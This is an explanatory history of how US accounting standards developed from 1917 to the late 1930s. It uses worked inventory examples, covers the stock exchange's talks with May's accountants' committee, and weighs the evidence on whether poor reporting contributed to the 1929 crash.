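# How US accounting standards emerged, 1917 to 1973, and what their history implies for AI safety criteria

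## What do accounting standards decide?

Accounting standards are rules for turning what a company does in a year (buying, selling, borrowing, wearing out its machines) into the figures it publishes. In the United States, the methods and rules that published accounts should follow are called generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP. A private organization, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), now sets these standards, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives them legal force for publicly traded companies. Neither body existed in 1930, when managers largely chose their own methods. Reaching the present arrangement took four decades, two federal statutes and two earlier rule-making bodies run by accountants.

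### The two statements and their readers

A balance sheet shows what a company owns and owes on a single day. The SEC's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) summarizes it with the equation assets = liabilities + shareholders' equity. Assets include cash, buildings, patents and inventory (goods the company expects to sell). Liabilities are its debts and other obligations. Equity is what remains for the owners, so a higher figure for any asset also raises equity, unless a liability rises with it.

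An income statement covers a period, usually a year. The SEC's guide compares it to a flight of stairs, with sales at the top. The first big step down subtracts the cost of sales (what the company paid for the goods it sold) and leaves gross profit. Further steps subtract salaries, marketing, depreciation (the year's share of the cost of long-lived equipment), interest and tax, leaving net profit at the bottom.

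When a company buys goods, it keeps their cost on the balance sheet as an asset until it sells them, then moves the cost to the income statement as an expense. A cost that is still on the balance sheet at the end of the year does not reduce that year's profit, and much of the argument in accounting is about when a cost should move.

Management prepares both statements. An auditor, an independent outside accountant, examines them and signs an opinion on whether they present the company's affairs fairly. *What Are Accounting Principles?* (King, 1951), a lecture by the SEC's then chief accountant, lists several kinds of reader: managers studying their competitors, bankers deciding on loans, regulators ruling on rate changes, courts handling companies in distress, and people wondering whether to buy or sell shares. Most of them have no access to the company's books, so they rely on the published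 figures and whatever they know about how the company arrived at them.

### One year's trading, three profits

Suppose a firm starts the year with no inventory. It buys 100 units at $10 each, later buys 100 identical units at $14, and sells 100 units at $20. Apart from wages, rent and tax, the firm has spent $2,400, taken in $2,000, and has 100 units left. Nobody disputes these facts, but they don't settle how much of the $2,400 to count as the cost of the units sold and how much as the cost of the units left.

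| | Oldest units first | Newest units first | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of the units sold | $1,000 | $1,400 | $1,200 |
| **Profit** | **$1,000** | **$600** | **$800** |
| Unsold units on the balance sheet | $1,400 | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| Change in cash | −$400 | −$400 | −$400 |

Accountants call the first method FIFO, for "first in, first out", and the second LIFO, for "last in, first out". The average method spreads the $2,400 evenly over 200 units, at $12 each. Profit is two-thirds higher under FIFO than under LIFO, but the firm has the same amount of cash.

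Accountants assume an order in which goods are used, rather than tracking which units were sold and charging what those units cost. May (1950), in *LIFO (Last In, First Out) and FIFO (First In, First Out)*, explained why they had long avoided such tracking. George O. May had led the accounting profession's talks with the New York Stock Exchange in the early 1930s. He described a steel company with heaps of ore, all of one grade, bought at different times and prices. If the accounts followed the actual heap, a manager could set the year's profit by telling the crew where to dig. An assumed order prevents this because it applies whatever the crew does. FIFO and LIFO are conventions about cost, and May warned against reading either name literally. Under LIFO, the steel company might even charge this year's sales with the cost of ore still waiting at a port on the upper lakes, which could not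 have gone into the furnace.

Both methods have serious arguments behind them. FIFO is close to how most firms move their goods, and it leaves unsold stock on the balance sheet at recent prices. The argument for LIFO is that a firm must replace the 100 units it sold to stay in business, which costs $1,400 at the latest price. Of the $1,000 that FIFO reports as profit, $400 must therefore go toward restocking, and the owners are free to take out only $600. May thought the justification for LIFO, if it had one, was that it sets sales and costs against each other in dollars of roughly the same purchasing power. He also thought it did so very imperfectly, and that it left an inventory figure on the balance sheet with no relation to present-day costs or values. Under LIFO, a firm that never runs down its stock could still be showing those first units at $10 each decades later.

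Over a long enough period, the methods give the same total profit. If the firm buys nothing more and sells its remaining 100 units at $20 the next year, it reports a second-year profit of $600 under FIFO, $1,000 under LIFO and $800 under average cost. The two-year total is $1,600 under every method, so the choice of method only moves profit from one year to another. The equal totals do little to help someone who bought or sold shares, or made a loan, based on the first year's figure. And if the firm keeps restocking while prices keep rising, the totals can continue to differ more or less indefinitely.

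In July 1947 the accounting profession's own rule-making committee accepted all three methods in its Accounting Research Bulletin No. 29, which May quotes. Companies were to choose the one that "most clearly reflects periodic income". This test gives little guidance, because the methods rest on different ideas of what a year's income is, and a company has to choose among those ideas before it can apply the test. May had disagreed with this part of the bulletin when it came out, and he believed that by 1950 most companies were choosing on expediency, with tax the main consideration. Congress had allowed LIFO for tax purposes in 1938 and 1939, on condition that a company also used it in its ordinary accounts. When prices are rising, LIFO gives a lower profit and so a lower tax bill. A firm that reported $600 may therefore have chosen LIFO to save tax, without having any view of what income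 is.

Companies have similar room for choice throughout the income statement, not just in inventory. A $1,200 machine costs $300 a year if the company spreads the price evenly over four years and $200 a year if it spreads it over six. The yearly cost depends on the method, here spreading the price evenly, and on a guess about how long the machine will last. A standard can settle the method but not the guess, though it can require the company to say that it is guessing and to explain how.

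### Four remedies, and what each does for an investor

Suppose two firms, A and B, each did exactly the year's trading above. A uses FIFO and reports $1,000, while B uses LIFO and reports $600. An investor who sees only those two numbers will prefer A, even though the firms' trading was identical. King made the same point with one company that earned $2.50 a share and another that earned $5.00. Those figures show which company did better only if both calculated them on substantially the same principles.

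Disclosure is the lightest remedy. Each firm names its method, normally in the notes to its accounts. The investor then knows that the $400 gap may come from the bookkeeping, but needs a number to tell how much of it does. May wanted companies on LIFO to publish the current cost of their stock, actual or approximate, beside the balance sheet figure. B would then report stock of $1,000 with a current cost of $1,400. Since B began the year with no stock, the whole $400 difference belongs to this year, and adding it back to B's profit gives $1,000, the same as A's. Disclosure that includes amounts can therefore do a lot to help investors compare companies. But readers have to do the conversion themselves, one company and one accounting choice at a time, and a reader comparing thirty companies may well not bother.

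Consistency means that one company uses the same method from year to year. Without it, B could report $600 in a year when it wanted a low tax bill and switch to FIFO when it wanted to impress a lender. With it, the investor can set B's profit beside B's profit last year and be fairly sure that a change reflects the business. Consistency does nothing for the comparison between A and B. Both firms can keep faithfully to their methods for twenty years and go on reporting different profits from identical trade. (The FASB now also uses the word for several companies using one method in the same year. The older and narrower sense is the one that matters for most of this history.)

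The investor choosing between A and B wants comparability, which means accounting methods similar enough to show real similarities and differences between companies. The direct way to achieve this is to require every company to use the same method. Both firms would report $1,000 if required to use FIFO, or $600 if required to use LIFO. Either rule would make them comparable, so a standard can achieve comparability without anyone having shown that its method is the best one.

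A and B are identical only because the example makes them so. Suppose instead that B's selling prices follow the cost of new stock almost at once, while A sells at prices it fixed when it bought the goods. The 1947 bulletin regarded LIFO as possibly the better fit for a business like B's, but the same reasoning does not apply to A. Requiring a single method would then hide a difference that an investor ought to see. FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018) accepts that allowing alternative methods for the same thing reduces comparability, but it also states that "comparability is not uniformity", since making unlike things look alike helps no one. Accountants fought for decades over how far to go toward one method for all, and how much to leave to each company's management.

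B's auditor can test the count of units in the warehouse, trace the $10 and the $14 to invoices, and recalculate the closing inventory using B's own method. The FASB's framework gives almost exactly this procedure as its example of indirect verification. If B actually has 80 units, or paid $13 for the second batch, the audit should find the error. But as long as GAAP permits either method, neither A's auditor nor B's has grounds to object to the client's choice. Both can do flawless work and sign, and the investor will still have two audited profits, $400 apart, for the same year's trade.

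Auditors test accounts against a criterion, and in the 1940s that criterion was poorly defined. King (1948), in *Generally Accepted Accounting Principles*, quoted the standard opinion of the time, in which the auditor declared that the accounts "present fairly" the company's position and results, in conformity with GAAP applied on the same basis as the year before. The wording grew out of an earlier phrase, "accepted principles of accounting", which Storey (1964), in *The Search for Accounting Principles*, traced to the accountants' talks with the stock exchange. King observed that the words about accepted principles had tremendous importance because they were the yardstick for judging whether accounts were dependable, yet he could find no complete and authoritative statement of those principles. A clean opinion therefore gave an investor some assurance that a company's accounts were consistent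 from year to year, but the investor had only this incompletely written body of principles to rely on when comparing the company with others.

The remedies also depend on one another. When a company says it uses LIFO, readers have to take its word for it until somebody checks. If the company promises to use the same method every year, outsiders will find it hard to hold it to that promise unless it has to disclose changes. Requiring one method means that someone has to choose the method and be able to make companies use it, a problem the other three remedies can mostly avoid.

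### Standard-setter, auditor, regulator

A standard-setter decides which accounting methods are acceptable for all companies. In the inventory example, it decides whether companies may use all three methods or only one. Management applies the standards to its own company's transactions and chooses a method where the standards allow more than one. A separate auditor examines the company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they comply with the standards.

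The regulator's requirements have the force of law. Under the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, companies that offer shares to the public or list them on an exchange must file financial statements, and the SEC requires an independent accountant to certify them. The SEC can also make a company amend accounts that the agency finds unsound. Congress gave the SEC power to prescribe accounting methods itself, but the agency has mostly left that work to private bodies. In a policy statement on the FASB, the SEC (2003) recognized the board's standards as "generally accepted" for the purposes of federal securities law but reserved its authority to direct otherwise. In a study for Congress the same year, SEC staff noted that the agency could overturn an FASB standard by passing its own rule, and had rarely done so.

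Separating these jobs helps identify who is at fault when accounts mislead. If B's warehouse is half empty, B's management has misreported and its auditor may have missed it. If B files accounts that break the rules and nothing happens, the regulator may be at fault. But an investor who chose A over B because $1,000 is more than $600 has no grounds for complaint against either auditor, because both firms followed the rules and the rules allowed both figures.

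Most of this history involves four bodies. Two belonged to the national organization of public accountants, called the American Institute of Accountants until 1957 and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants since then. "The Institute" refers to the organization under either name.

- **1934:** Congress creates the Securities and Exchange Commission.
- **1939:** The Institute's Committee on Accounting Procedure begins its Accounting Research Bulletins, of which it issues 51 by 1959.
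- **1959:** The Institute replaces the Committee with the Accounting Principles Board, whose part-time members issue 31 Opinions by 1973.
- **1973:** The Financial Accounting Standards Board, full-time and independent of the Institute, takes over.

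## How did American companies report before 1933, and did it matter to the crash?

In the 1920s, an American company could sell shares to the public and disclose very little about how it used the money. No federal agency regulated the accounts of publicly traded companies. State corporation laws, with rare exceptions, did not require companies to send shareholders audited statements, as Zeff (2021) explains in *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting*. Many companies published accounts anyway, but they decided what to report. After share prices collapsed in October 1929, many people concluded that poor accounting had contributed. The idea is plausible and influenced the reforms of the 1930s, but the evidence for it is fairly weak.

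### Who could demand accounts

The states also had securities laws, known as "blue sky" laws. In a speech, *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market* (Sommer, 1973), SEC commissioner A. A. Sommer described this kind of regulation as putting government in the position of judging whether a share offering was sound or fair, which is different from making a company report every year. The laws were also easy to avoid. According to Zeff, companies got around the state commissions by trading their shares across state lines. Binz and Graham (2022), in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, add that a firm could move its legal home to a friendlier state, and that the states competed with one another.

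Railroads were the main exception. The Interstate Commerce Commission, their federal regulator, issued a standard classification of operating expenses in 1894 and revised it in 1901. In 1907, after Congress had widened its powers, the Commission standardized the railroads' reports too. Previts, in *American Accountancy, An Overview, 1900-1925*, notes that New York's Public Service Commission wrote similar rules for gas, electric, telephone and street railway companies from 1908. So Americans had tried uniform accounting on a large scale well before anyone proposed it for manufacturers. But regulators wrote these rules for their own use. According to Previts, regulation did not noticeably change the information utility shareholders received until 1920 and 1921, when Congress and the Federal Power Commission tightened the requirements.

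The New York Stock Exchange, a private organization that could refuse to list a company's shares, was the only body with much leverage over how a manufacturer or a department store reported. It bargained with each applicant over terms, and *The work of the Stock Exchange* prints some of them. A company that announced earnings for part of a year had to give the figure after depreciation, interest and income tax, estimating those items if necessary. The exchange also asked companies to publish earnings every quarter, but *The work of the Stock Exchange* concedes that it could not always get them to agree. Seasonal businesses objected that a run of losses followed by one huge profit would mislead people. Others said that quarterly figures were too easy to manipulate, since a dry goods store could hold a bargain sale just before the quarter ended.

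The exchange urged companies to have their accounts audited but did not require it for most of this period. Binz and Graham date the audit requirement to July 1933, and it applied only to new listings. Companies already listed kept their old agreements until the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 took effect.

Even when a company paid for an audit, an investor who relied on it had little recourse if the auditor had been careless. Previts describes a 1919 case in which an investor bought shares relying on a statement certified by the firm Lybrand, Ross Brothers and Montgomery. He lost money and sued the firm for negligence. The court dismissed the claim, holding that the firm owed him no duty because he had no contract with it. While courts took that view, auditors had no strong legal reason to press their clients for the information investors wanted.

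### The 1917 bulletin

The closest thing to national accounting rules came from bank lending. Federal Reserve banks bought businesses' short-term IOUs from commercial banks at slightly below face value, and in 1917 the Federal Reserve Board called for accountants to certify the financial statements supporting those IOUs. The first chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wanted to go much further, with standard forms for financial statements, standard audit procedures and a national register of public accountants.

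Most of the plan came to nothing, but it led to a booklet of tentative proposals on how to audit a company and lay out its balance sheet and income statement. The FTC issued the booklet with the help of the Institute and the Federal Reserve. An Institute committee did much of the drafting, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Status of GAAP*, and the Federal Reserve published it as *Uniform Accounting*. Accountants nicknamed it their bible, and about 65,000 copies were distributed before it was revised in 1929.

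Despite its title, the booklet left most accounting choices to professional judgment. Uniform procedures and formats leave many of these choices open. A manual can require every balance sheet to list inventory on the same line without settling whether the firm in the earlier example should report unsold goods of $1,400 or $1,000. For Previts, the main lesson of the episode is that the government's plan assumed a structure of fundamental principles that did not yet exist. A federal tax regulation of 1918 had the same problem. It ordinarily accepted "approved standard methods of accounting" as reflecting income, although no one had drawn up an approved set.

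Accountants knew they had no common authority to follow. The SEC Historical Society quotes one who complained in 1909 that lawyers had a Supreme Court, while in accounting each practitioner was "a law unto himself". It probably also mattered who wrote the rules. The Institute's members earned their living by exercising judgment and were resisting federal licensing at the time, so they had little reason to write rules that would bind them.

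Later printings dropped the word "uniform" from the booklet's title, which became *Approved Methods for the Preparation of Balance Sheet Statements*. The revision came out under another title in May 1929, five months before the crash.

### What shareholders could not see

Some respectable people defended keeping company accounts secret. Roberts, in *American Accountancy, An Overview, 1875-1900*, found that bookkeeping textbooks as late as the 1920s had a chapter on "private books", the accounts that owners kept from outsiders. A 1923 textbook warned that competitors might exploit the figures, employees who learned how large the profits were might ask for higher wages, and the public might take high profits for profiteering and organize a boycott. It also admitted that owners sometimes had dishonesty to hide.

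William Z. Ripley, an economist at Harvard, attacked this habit in "Stop, Look, Listen! The Shareholder's Right to Adequate Information", published in the *Atlantic Monthly* in September 1926. *Time* magazine reported that month that he wanted companies to fully disclose their income and the condition of their properties and inventories. He also called on the FTC to pursue the matter vigorously. Ripley repeated the appeal in a book, *Main Street and Wall Street* (1927), which its publisher had to reprint in the month it came out. George O. May, then senior partner of the accounting firm Price, Waterhouse & Co., feared that the government would take over accounting. In 1926 his firm offered to advise the stock exchange, which accepted. May then persuaded the Institute to offer its help as well, but the exchange declined.

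The most obvious failing was a missing sales figure. Suppose two companies each report a profit of $1 million and nothing else about the year. One had sales of $5 million and costs of $4 million, so it can absorb a bad year. The other had sales of $50 million and costs of $49 million, so a cost increase of about 2 percent would wipe out its profit. A shareholder who sees only the profit cannot tell which kind of company he has invested in.

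Other practices affected the figures that companies did publish. One was to write up assets, which means replacing the cost of land or buildings in the accounts with a higher appraised value. Suppose a company has property that cost $5 million and debts of $3 million, which leaves equity of $2 million. If an appraiser values the property at $7 million and the company adopts that figure, its equity doubles to $4 million, although it has received no money. Its debts are now smaller than its equity, which may reassure a lender who would otherwise have refused a loan. The appraisal may be right, but management chooses the appraiser and the timing, and readers of the accounts may not know that the property was appraised.

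How often companies did this is less clear than the reformers assumed. An article from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a free-market advocacy group, cites a study of the accounting policies of 110 randomly chosen companies on the exchange, which it says contradicts the popular belief in arbitrary write-ups. FEE has an interest in that conclusion because it sees the charge as a prime justification for government intrusion into accounting. Still, a random sample is better evidence of usual practice than a few notorious cases.

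Companies could also keep a cost out of the income statement by charging it to surplus, the running total of profits kept in the business. For example, a company might earn $1 million before counting a $400,000 loss on closing a factory. It would report a profit of $600,000 if it included the loss in income, but $1 million if it charged the loss directly to surplus. Surplus would end the year at the same figure either way, so readers could detect the charge from the balance sheet only if the company showed what it had added to and deducted from surplus.

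It was worse when a company combined its earned surplus with other kinds, such as the gain from writing up a building. A gain the company had never earned could then hide a loss. In a statement following a September 1929 report, printed in *The work of the Stock Exchange*, the exchange's listing committee told companies that a separate and accurate figure for earned surplus was becoming more important, because investors were paying more attention to earnings.

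The September report dealt with a related trick involving dividends paid in new shares instead of cash. Suppose a company issues a share as a dividend and deducts $10 for it from its surplus, or accumulated profits, while the share trades at $100. A second company that receives the share might record $100 of income. One of the listing terms in *The work of the Stock Exchange* limits the receiving company to recording the $10 that the issuer deducted. The exchange probably wrote this term because at least one company had been recording more.

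Hidden reserves worked in the opposite direction. In a good year a company would charge more depreciation than it needed, or set money aside for losses it did not expect, and in a bad year it would add the excess back to profit without disclosing it. Real profits of $10 million and then $2 million could appear as $6 million in both years. Bankers tended to like this caution, but it misled shareholders. Those who sold after the good year sold too cheaply, and those who bought after the bad year paid for steady profits that the business did not have.

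Write-ups and charges to surplus may have encouraged people to overpay for shares before the crash, but a company building up hidden reserves in 1928 was reporting lower earnings than it had, which should have held its share price down. Nobody can tell from a list of abuses which effect was larger.

### What companies already published

George Benston, a professor at the University of Rochester, argued in 1973 that voluntary reporting had been working reasonably well before Congress stepped in. Sommer's speech was a reply to Benston, and it used Benston's own counts of companies on the New York exchange against him. By Sommer's reading, 38 percent of the companies did not disclose their sales before the 1934 Act, and 54 percent did not disclose their cost of goods sold.

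The same figures can support either Benston or Sommer. No law required these companies to publish their sales, yet 62 percent did, far more than the picture of universal secrecy suggests. Previts names U.S. Steel, Equitable Life and General Motors among the companies that led the way. On the other hand, an investor comparing companies in an industry would regularly have found one that did not disclose its sales. Sommer thought this was not adequate disclosure, and added that even Benston agreed sales were important.

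Companies had reasons of their own to report. Archambault and Archambault, in *Financial Reporting among Unregulated Industrial Companies in 1920*, used entries in a Moody's investment manual to show that companies were more likely to publish a balance sheet and an income statement if their securities traded on an exchange or if they had issued shares in the past three years. That fits the idea that companies tell investors more when they need their money. However, Binz and Graham found that raising capital was not a prominent factor in whether companies disclosed sales.

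Sommer also gave a more recent example of voluntary disclosure. In 1969, the SEC proposed that companies with several lines of business should report on each one. Critics replied that more and more companies were already doing so, but the SEC went ahead. A later survey of 70 companies that gave this breakdown in their SEC filings found that only 45 also gave one in their annual reports to shareholders, and only 33 gave much the same breakdown in both. This evidence is from a later era, but it suggests that companies will leave a good deal out of a report when they are free to, even if they have already made the information public elsewhere.

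### Did better accounts soften the crash?

If bad accounting fed the boom, the share prices of companies with better accounts should have fallen less in the crash. Barton and Waymire (2004), in *Investor protection under unregulated financial reporting*, tested this on 540 common stocks traded on the New York Stock Exchange in October 1929. They found that companies with higher-quality financial reporting before that month saw their share prices fall less during it, and that reporting was better where managers had stronger incentives to meet investors' demands.

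The second finding makes the first harder to interpret. Companies chose how well to report, so the good reporters probably differed in other ways, and one of those differences may have protected their shares. Leftwich (2004), discussing the paper, accepted the result about incentives as incontrovertible, if not very surprising. He called the result about the crash "questionable" because of the limits of the theory and the tests.

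Even if the result is right, it doesn't support the popular story that bad reporting caused the crash. It compares companies with one another, and nearly all of them fell. If, to use invented numbers, good reporters fell by 20 percent and poor ones by 25, better accounts might explain the five-point difference but not the 20 points that both groups lost. Barton and Waymire asked a narrower question, whether good reporting lessened investors' losses.

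Researchers have also tested whether the missing information mattered by looking at what happened when companies had to provide it. Benston looked at share prices around the time companies filed their annual reports with the SEC and concluded that the filings were of little use to investors. Sommer called this a straw man, because investors had usually learned the earnings figure weeks before the filing. Binz and Graham avoided the problem by measuring price movements over the three days around each company's earnings announcements, before and after the 1934 Act.

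One of their measures imagines an investor who knows in advance which companies will report higher earnings and which lower, buys shares in the first group and bets against the second. The more this investor would make over the three days, the more the announcements were worth knowing. The other measure, the earnings response coefficient, is the *b* in a simple relation:

*share return = a + b × earnings news*

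A higher *b* means investors put more weight on the reported figure. Good news equal to 4 percent of the share price lifts the price by 2 percent if *b* is 0.5, and by 4 percent if *b* is 1.

Prices might have become more sensitive to earnings after 1934 for reasons other than the Act, so Binz and Graham compared companies that had left sales out of their published accounts before the Act with companies that had included them. The coefficient was about the same for both groups before the Act and rose more afterward for the companies that had withheld sales. The imaginary investor's profits rose for those companies and fell for the others. The effect was also stronger in industries and states where the SEC enforced the law more actively.

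The sales figures themselves do not seem to have been the main cause of the rise in the coefficient, which rose at once and then stayed roughly level, while companies began to disclose sales only gradually after 1934. Binz and Graham infer that not disclosing sales was partly a sign of other weaknesses in a company's reporting, which the Act's other provisions, such as stricter enforcement, helped to correct. This is decent evidence that investors in the more secretive companies had been getting poorer information. Binz and Graham do not estimate whether the improvement was worth its cost, and their study of 1934 cannot show what moved prices in 1929.

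Outright fraud is another possible link between reporting and the crash, but researchers disagree about how much of it there was. Binz and Graham recount that Benston searched the literature of the period and found no sign that fraud was more common before the Act than after it. The historian Joel Seligman criticized Benston's search method, did his own review, and found far more fraud before the Act. Fraud in this period is hard to count partly because insider trading and price fixing were often legal in the early 1900s, so writers of the time would not have called them fraud.

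Ivar Kreuger, the "Match King", argued openly that corporations should keep their finances secret. His securities were the most widely held in the world, according to Moussalli's timeline in the *Journal of Accountancy*. Investigators uncovered his pyramid scheme after his death in 1932, so its exposure came too late to explain the 1929 crash.

Congress mostly blamed manipulation and excessive speculation rather than poor accounting. It wrote in the 1934 Act that these had produced "sudden and unreasonable fluctuations" in the prices of securities. Better accounts are not an obvious cure for either. Sommer, who was defending the law, granted that disclosure does not prevent most manipulation, because reports on a company's finances do not reveal phony orders or improper short selling. He thought disclosure helped in other ways, such as by making managers drop questionable deals with insiders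 that they would have had to report.

Zeff reports that by 1930 the stock exchange was troubled by the number of different methods that companies were using for the same kind of transaction. None of the studies above addresses this directly. Benston counted the companies that published a sales figure, and Binz and Graham sorted companies in the same way, but a company could publish every line that Ripley asked for and still calculate its profit by a method that its competitors did not use. J. M. B. Hoxsey, who worked full-time for the exchange's listing committee, discussed investors' needs in an address to accountants, *Accounting for Investors* (Hoxsey, 1930). The exchange had declined the Institute's help before the crash, but in 1930 Hoxsey said that he welcomed it.

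## What did accountants and the stock exchange agree before Congress acted?

The Institute took up Hoxsey's invitation by forming a Special Committee on Co-operation with Stock Exchanges. George O. May chaired it, and its members were all senior partners of the six largest audit firms. Zeff thinks May drafted everything the committee sent to the exchange. After some correspondence on specific questions, the committee proposed a general scheme in a letter of September 22, 1932, which appears with the replies in the American Institute of Accountants' *Audits of Corporate Accounts* (1934). Companies would stay free to choose their accounting methods, provided they wrote the methods down, disclosed them and kept to them. The exchange liked the idea but never made companies file the statement of methods that the scheme depended on.

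### Why May opposed uniform rules

May's committee thought it was misleading to call a balance sheet an instantaneous photograph of a company, as the Harvard economist Ripley had done. A large company spends money in one year to earn profits in later years, and revaluing everything it owns every December would be a vast job. The results would also swing with prices and the mood of the appraisers. Accountants therefore start from what the company paid, and use conventions to decide how much of that cost to charge against this year's profit and how much to carry forward as an asset.

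These conventions left companies a lot of choice. The committee wrote that a year's depreciation charge could vary by 100 percent or more, depending on which accepted method a company used. The usual rule for inventory, "cost or market, whichever is lower", could also produce different figures. Suppose a company holds two lots of goods that cost $100 each, and their market values are now $70 and $130. Its inventory is $170 if it applies the rule to each lot, but $200 if it applies the rule to the total, because total cost and total market value are both $200. According to the committee, choices like this frequently determined whether a company showed a profit or a loss.

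One option was for a competent authority to choose detailed rules and bind every company of a given class to them, as regulators had done with the railroads. The committee called the arguments against doing this for industrial companies "overwhelming", but did not list them. Storey thinks the railroads' unhappy experience had deterred the members. The committee's main argument in the letter was that few conventions, if any, were so much better than the alternatives that accountants should accept nothing else. That may well be true, but companies' accounts can be compared if they all use the same method, even if it isn't the best one.

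According to Storey, May also believed that most companies already reported satisfactorily. The six firms were paid by the companies that uniform rules would have bound, which is probably relevant too.

The committee thought it was "relatively unimportant to the investor what precise rules or conventions are adopted", as long as the investor knew which method a company used and could be sure that it used the same one every year. The two lots of goods show why consistency matters. If a company applies the rule to each lot at the start of the year and to the total at the end, the recorded value of the same goods rises from $170 to $200, and the company reports $30 of profit that it never made.

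The committee also observed that shareholders in a large corporation could no longer realistically change its management, so they could only keep their shares, buy more or sell. An investor making that decision usually has to compare companies, and consistency is not enough for that. In January 1932 the exchange's listing committee had written to company heads about its efforts to secure "reasonable uniformity" in annual reports (the letter was reprinted in the *Journal of Accountancy* item *Corporation Reports*), but May's scheme would have left most of the differences between companies in place.

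### How the scheme would work

The exchange would first get every listed company to accept a few broad principles. Within those limits, each company would choose its own methods and describe them in a written statement. Its board would adopt the statement, which would bind the company's accounting staff. The company would file a copy with the exchange and give one to any shareholder who asked, for a reasonable fee if necessary. It would promise to follow the same methods every year and to tell its shareholders and the exchange about any material change. The auditor would report whether the accounts followed the methods in the statement.

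The committee wanted these statements to be fairly detailed. A company would have to say which kinds of property it depreciated, on what basis and at what rates. For inventory, it would have to summarize the instructions it gave to the people who took it, rather than just write "cost or market". It would also have to disclose whether it ever charged losses to reserves instead of to income. The committee hoped that investors could then judge how cautious a company was and how closely it followed standard practice. But the statements would describe methods without giving amounts, so an investor could not use them to convert one company's profit to another's basis.

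The scheme gave no one the job of banning poor methods that fell within the broad principles. As Storey explains, it relied heavily on public opinion to get rid of them. That would have worked only if enough shareholders asked for the statements, understood them and complained.

The scheme came largely from Britain. May had trained in England as an articled clerk (an apprentice accountant) from 1892 to 1897 (Flesher and Previts, 2014, *Preparing an Accounting Professional*). Storey traces the scheme to the British Companies Acts, which had required companies to disclose information since 1844. Companies had to publish audited balance sheets, but the Acts did not prescribe accounting methods. The law treated a company much like a large partnership, whose owners could settle their own accounting as long as they did not harm creditors.

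The main American addition was a written list of accepted principles, which Britain did not have. Storey suggests two reasons why Britain could do without one and the United States probably couldn't. British managers and bankers were a small group who knew and respected one another, while American business was more regional. And in large American corporations, people generally thought managers' interests conflicted with shareholders'. The American scheme also had no law like the Companies Acts behind it, so it depended on honest managers and competent auditors.

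### The five principles

The committee offered five principles as a start. It suggested consulting a small group of company officials, lawyers and accountants before settling on a list. Each of the five would stop a particular abuse:

1. A company should not count a profit until it has made a sale and can reasonably expect payment. This would stop companies from treating a rise in the value of an asset as income, or from charging ordinary expenses against the rise so that they never reached the income statement. The committee allowed an exception for industries such as meatpacking, which valued stock at selling prices because they could not determine its cost.
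2. A company should not use capital surplus to absorb costs that belong in the income statement. Capital surplus comes from sources other than past profits, such as the amount shareholders pay for new shares above their nominal value. The rule was aimed at companies that raised their reported profits by charging costs to surplus.
3. Profits that a subsidiary earned before its parent bought it are not the parent's profits. Without this rule, a company could pay $10 million for a business with $3 million of accumulated profits, have the business pay it a $3 million dividend, and report the dividend as income. It would only have recovered part of the purchase price.
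4. A company that holds some of its own shares should not report the dividends on them as income, because it is paying itself.
5. Debts owed by officers, employees and affiliated companies must appear separately. Otherwise a large loan to the company's president could pass for a customer's unpaid bill.

These rules were useful, but they mostly banned ways of inflating income. None of them specified whether to use FIFO or LIFO, or how to spread the cost of a machine over its useful life.

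### What the exchange adopted

In January 1933 the exchange's president, Richard Whitney, sent the five principles to the heads of listed companies. He asked companies with independent auditors to obtain a letter from the auditors answering six questions. These included whether the company applied its accounting system consistently and whether that system conformed to accepted practice and to the five principles. Whitney promised not to publish the answers, so shareholders did not get the disclosure that May's committee had wanted for them.

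Nine leading audit firms replied jointly that they agreed with the principles. They cautioned that an auditor's "yes" would not mean that all of a firm's clients used similar methods, even within one industry, or that the auditor would have chosen those methods himself. The firms assumed that the exchange wanted to know whether a company's practices had "substantial authority back of them", which is close to the test that the SEC adopted in 1938. They also thought an auditor should not override management's judgment if it was reasonable and honest and the difference was not major.

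The New York Stock Exchange (1933) reported in October that the replies showed "very general acceptance" of the five principles. It had heard from a large majority of the companies that regularly employed independent auditors. The replies are therefore good evidence that the principles were uncontroversial among audited companies, but little evidence about companies that had no auditor. The Exchange's listing committee now wanted all listed companies to follow the principles, or at least to draw shareholders' attention to any departure.

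May's committee then drafted a new form of auditor's certificate. It wanted auditors to sign a report, as auditors in England did, and always to include the words "in our opinion", because accounts are largely matters of judgment. The exchange approved the draft and, after some changes, so did the Controllers Institute, which represented companies' own accounting officers. By January 18, 1934 they had agreed on a statement that the accounts "fairly present, in accordance with accepted principles of accounting consistently maintained by the Company", the company's position and results.

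The 1932 letter had proposed that the auditor compare the accounts with the company's own statement of methods, which any shareholder could obtain. But Zeff notes that the exchange did not put the filing requirement into effect. The 1934 certificate instead referred readers to "accepted principles of accounting". A shareholder had nowhere to look these up, because nobody had written a full list, only five examples.

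Shortly before his death, May complained that people had forgotten this part of the plan. In a passage that Storey quotes, he recalled that the committee had designed the certificate only for listed companies that disclosed their methods. Auditors had since come to use it widely where readers could not find out even roughly which principles a company followed.

New laws may be part of the reason the exchange went no further. The chairman of its listing committee put May's letter in evidence at a Senate hearing in January 1933. Congress passed the Securities Act in May 1933, before the certificate existed, and the Securities Exchange Act in June 1934. Zeff writes that the legislation overtook the committee's efforts.

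### Truths or guides to action?

Three years later, auditors were signing the new certificate and still had no list of principles. Charles Couchman, who had served on May's committee, led a discussion of the problem at the Institute's October 1937 meeting. *To What Extent Can the Practice of Accounting Be Reduced to Rules* (Couchman, 1937) records the discussion. Harold Simpson, of the audit firm Peat, Marwick, Mitchell & Co., said that apart from the five principles, auditors had to rely on textbooks and scattered articles, many of them controversial. He asked whether the Institute could produce an authoritative guide.

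Gilbert Byrne, of Lybrand, Ross Bros. & Montgomery, had just won an Institute prize for an essay on the same question, reprinted as *Accounting Reduced to Rules and Standards*. He argued that the certificate assumed that accountants knew and agreed on certain principles, and that if no such principles existed, accountants had "stultified themselves". He thought accountants seemed to disagree because they confused principles with rules. He defined a principle as a fundamental truth, like an axiom in geometry, that nobody could reasonably dispute. Rules were attempts to apply principles, so they could differ and change. Byrne compared this to engineers who had used the same principles to build two quite different bridges over New York's East River.

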